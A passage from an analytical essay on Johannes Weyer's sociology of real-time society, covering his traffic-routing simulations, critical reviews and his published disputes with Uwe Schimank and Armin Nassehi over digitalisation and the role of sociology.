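Real-time routing cut congestion but also made driving more attractive, so more people took the car. Weyer's "somewhat disappointing" conclusion is that real-time control, at least in this form, makes traffic more efficient but not more sustainable. This holds against the ordinary simulation, but compared with fixed plans, real-time routing lowered the car share by 13.4 points and emissions by 12.6. The second comparison, which is much more favourable to the app, is arguably the more relevant one because the book contrasts the app with the atlas.

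Weyer also writes that fixed plans clearly worsened the indicators of travellers' satisfaction. Travellers did reach about a third fewer destinations, but their satisfaction score rose more than in either of the other scenarios. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether people would accept a policy.

Adding political goals gave slightly worse results on most measures. None of the reported figures show whether traffic in the city centre went down, so these results don't show that the idea failed. A city might well accept a few more jams elsewhere in return for quieter streets in the centre.

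The scenario also assumes that navigation companies would cooperate, although Weyer doubts that any state can control them in detail. If they did cooperate, drivers could not tell whether a suggested route was the fastest or the one the city preferred, unless the company disclosed it. Drivers could still ignore the suggestion, but they would not know what they were agreeing to if they followed it. A council that wants a city toll has to defend it in public, and it should have to do the same for the priorities it asks a company to put into its software.

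## How the book was received and disputed

The German social science website Soziopolis reviewed the book in 2019, the year it came out. The review's title, *Prognostizierst du noch oder simulierst du schon?*, means "Are you still predicting, or are you already simulating?" and plays on an old Ikea slogan. Weyer tends to conflate prediction with simulation. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, while a simulator like SimCo shows what would happen in a model city if its council introduced a toll. In the 2022 paper, Weyer writes that his experiments make it possible to forecast "conceivable" future developments, which sounds more like a what-if exercise than a forecast.

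### The exchange with Uwe Schimank

The longer dispute took place in TATuP, a journal of technology assessment. Uwe Schimank, a social theorist at the University of Bremen, reviewed the book in the first issue of 2021 under the title *Sorge ohne Fatalismus* (2021) ("Concern Without Fatalism"), with a subtitle about the ambivalences of ever deeper digitalisation. Weyer submitted a reply in June, which the journal printed in December as *Gegendarstellung* (2021), the German word for a published correction. Schimank's one-page rejoinder, *Replik auf J. Weyers Gegendarstellung* (2021), came directly after it.

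Weyer writes that Schimank's review is full of errors and false claims. He complains that Schimank discusses topics that are not in the book, including "ambivalence" and "transintentionality" (outcomes that go beyond what anybody intended).

A reviewer can reasonably describe a book in terms its author doesn't use, and both of these terms fit. Weyer sees both gains and dangers in real-time planning, and no driver in his navigation example wants the traffic jams. He makes the same point about people hoarding toilet paper at the start of the pandemic in a 2020 essay included in his *Das Virus der Systemtheorie* (2021) ("The Virus of Systems Theory"). There he borrows Schimank's phrase for the interplay of many people's actions, which he calls a central problem for sociology to explain. Weyer's complaint is fair only if Schimank presented the terms as Weyer's own.

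They also disagree about the book's framework. According to Weyer, Schimank repeatedly analyses smart technology in factual, social and temporal dimensions. Weyer replies that he mentions these only once, in passing, on page 17. His own framework has three levels, with a chapter on each: people using machines (micro), organisations managing risk (meso) and the steering of complex systems (macro).

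The order of the chapters supports Weyer, and Schimank may have given a passing remark too much weight. But Weyer himself used the three dimensions, which come from Niklas Luhmann, in the 2020 essay, which he published a month before his letter to TATuP appeared. He used them to explain how digital technology makes society more complex. People have more options (factual), there is less slack between planning and acting (temporal), and many independent decisions combine into effects such as online outrage (social).

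Weyer's complaint about omissions is stronger. He says that readers of the review learn nothing about the three levels or the empirical studies he presents for each. Schimank had only two pages, but a review that leaves out the studies gives readers little chance to judge whether the evidence supports the argument.

The last point concerns loss of control. Weyer agrees that this is an important theme in the book, but he objects that Schimank's reading contradicts the empirical findings. Weyer did interpret his survey of drivers as evidence against a loss of control. However, he describes such a loss in his account of the Air France crash, and he had already raised the question in the title of his 2016 lecture, so Schimank's worry has a basis in Weyer's own work. The surveys and the accidents support different conclusions, and a reader can reasonably give more weight to the accidents.

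Two later sections of Weyer's letter are headed "Modelling versus social theory" and "Abstract conjectures vs. empirical testing". Weyer had already drawn these contrasts in criticising Armin Nassehi, a sociologist in Munich. In late 2020, a few months before Schimank's review, TATuP published "Patterns Without Value", Weyer's two-page attack on Nassehi's book.

### Was society digital before computers?

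Nassehi (2019), in *Muster* ("Patterns"), starts by asking what problem digitalisation solves. He complains that most writers take the technology for granted and study its effects on work, privacy or people's self-image. In his view, a technology can succeed only if it connects with how a society already works. Radio, for example, needed centralised states, the idea of reaching a whole population and something to say to a varied public. Nassehi therefore looks for what was "digital" about modern society before it had digital technology.

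Nassehi answers that modern society has hidden patterns, which people can understand only by digital means. Statisticians already found such patterns in large sets of figures in the nineteenth century, and companies, police forces and city planners now look for them with computers. He therefore calls digitalisation a sociological project, although most people who carry it out are not sociologists.

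Nassehi accepts that computers made a difference. He recalls typing his student papers on a Robotron 202, a heavy East German machine on which every correction left a visible mark. On a computer, he could revise a text until the end without leaving a trace, and he insists that this did more than make writing easier or faster.

He also distrusts labels that reduce a society to one feature. He points out that people in an "accelerated society" sometimes have to wait, and admits that he would be sceptical of his own subtitle, "Theory of the Digital Society", on somebody else's book. "Real-time society" has the same weakness, because many important things, such as getting permission to build a railway line, still take years.

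### What Weyer thinks is new

Weyer objects first to Nassehi's analogies. Nassehi sees a good fit between computers, which work with zeros and ones, and Luhmann's theory, in which each field of society works with a pair of values, such as true and untrue in science. Weyer does not see what this fit explains. He adds that Nassehi also uses fifteenth-century printing as an example, although systems theorists themselves hold that society then had a fundamentally different structure, based on social rank.

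In the 2020 essay, Weyer jokes that people rode on four wheels before the car was invented, but that nobody would call this a contribution to understanding car-based society. The joke is a little unfair, because existing roads and a demand for transport helped the car spread, and Nassehi is trying to explain that kind of success.

Weyer's main reply is that machine learning can find patterns in data that are still changing, whereas nineteenth-century statisticians had old data and produced a static picture of the past. He agrees that today's algorithms calculate much as those statisticians did. But a passenger can now learn about a train delay that nobody could have foreseen ten minutes earlier. Weyer asks what people would think of weather experts who only reported the weather of the day before yesterday. He calls the new phenomenon "accelerated patterns", combining Nassehi's interest in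 regularity with Hartmut Rosa's interest in speed.

Weyer adds that real-time control was impossible in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. That goes too far, since air traffic controllers were using live radar to direct aircraft decades before smartphones. The newer development is that a company can follow huge numbers of ordinary people and send each of them different advice. Nassehi's comparison with social statistics does not capture this substantial change.

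Weyer also accuses Nassehi and Rosa of jumping between the individual and society as a whole, and of paying too little attention to what lies between, such as firms, schools and transport systems. His example is the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. By Weyer's account, Nassehi concludes that the on-board computer worked correctly but had faulty data. Weyer cites investigations that found failures in management, communication, certification, pilot training and the design of the controls.

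These accounts are partly compatible. In Weyer's analysis of the Überlingen collision, the warning system also worked as its designers intended. But Weyer goes further and asks why an organisation combined people and machines in such a dangerous way. The answer is more useful to an airline or a regulator, and that usefulness supports his approach better than the dispute about whether society was always digital.

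### What sociologists should do

The dispute is also about the purpose of sociology. In the title essay of *Das Virus der Systemtheorie*, Weyer describes a dream in which Germany's leading sociologists meet in Berlin in February 2020, as the pandemic arrives. They have data on how people behave, some of it from tracking apps, and can build artificial societies on a computer. They agree to spend two weeks simulating whether people would obey a lockdown and how it would affect infections, public satisfaction, the economy and carbon emissions.

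In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, a physicist, a statistician, a neurologist and a mathematician wrote a joint statement for Germany's four big research organisations. Weyer says it strongly influenced the government. They compared their institutes' models and recommended containing the virus, relaxing restrictions step by step and changing the measures if the situation got out of control. Weyer asks why no sociologist took part. He thinks researchers in these disciplines understand too little about social behaviour, and that sociologists should be able to tell a government which measures would persuade people to keep their distance or take the bus.

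Weyer puts much of the blame on Luhmann's followers, whose theory leaves no room for a government that imposes a lockdown on all of society. He quotes the systems theorist Rudolf Stichweh as admitting that the theory did not currently apply. This is a difficulty for the theory but not necessarily a fatal one, because a government can close every school in the country without knowing how to improve their teaching.

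Nassehi is a weaker example than Weyer suggests. He sat on the expert council that advised the state of North Rhine-Westphalia on the pandemic. Weyer says that Nassehi could certainly not have forecast the pandemic's course or compared different measures, but also that the two reports Nassehi worked on made recommendations similar to those of the four research organisations. If so, the example does not show that having a pure theorist on the council led to worse advice.

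Nassehi says his book is not meant as a guide to action. Sabine Maasen and Jan-Hendrik Passoth, who edited a 2020 volume on digital sociology, went further. They asked whether sociologists should answer the public's questions about digitalisation or instead ask where those questions come from and who wants them answered. Weyer compares this to capitulating to reality. He also notes that the volume lacks modern computer methods, such as agent-based modelling and the automated analysis of texts and social networks.

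Weyer is right that sociologists who never offer answers can hardly complain when governments ask physicists. But his dream also shows why somebody should keep a critical distance. In it, sociologists collect data from people's phones, work out the state of society and advise the government on how to change behaviour. They would be running the data loop the book describes, and Weyer does not ask who would oversee them.

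It is also unclear whether their forecasts would be accurate. Weyer holds up climate research as an example because, he says, its forecasts have so far proved remarkably accurate. He also writes that models can only give probabilities, since we can foresee that continued snowfall will cause an avalanche, but it is hard to say when and where. His group's transport experiments, however, compare one simulated scenario with another. A test like the one climate models have passed would require the group to forecast the effect of a real city toll before its introduction and then check the result.

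Weyer struggled to start this debate. He reports that the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit* and several sociology journals rejected his essays, and that only his piece on Nassehi was published, in TATuP. He suspects that neither sociologists nor the wider public want to discuss the state of the discipline. Editors may also have disliked his tone, since he calls systems theory a virus and says that Rosa is sliding into the esoteric.

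### Later uses

The book's reception was thin, with two reviews and an exchange of letters, all in German. A 2020 Research Outreach article presents the main ideas in English, but Weyer's team helped produce it, so it offers little evidence of how far the book reached other researchers.

Weyer has continued to develop the idea. In 2022 he set sociologists three tasks: to treat machines as participants in social life, to explain how social order forms and changes at digital speed, and to find out how anyone can steer complex systems. By then he held a senior professorship in sustainable mobility at Dortmund, and his three example studies were all about transport.

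The 2022 paper dates from November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Weyer mentions "intelligent" systems in it, but his examples are smart health care and self-driving cars. The closest he comes to discussing a conversational machine is in the 2020 essay, where he cites a laboratory experiment in which some people lied to a robot called BERT to avoid hurting its feelings.
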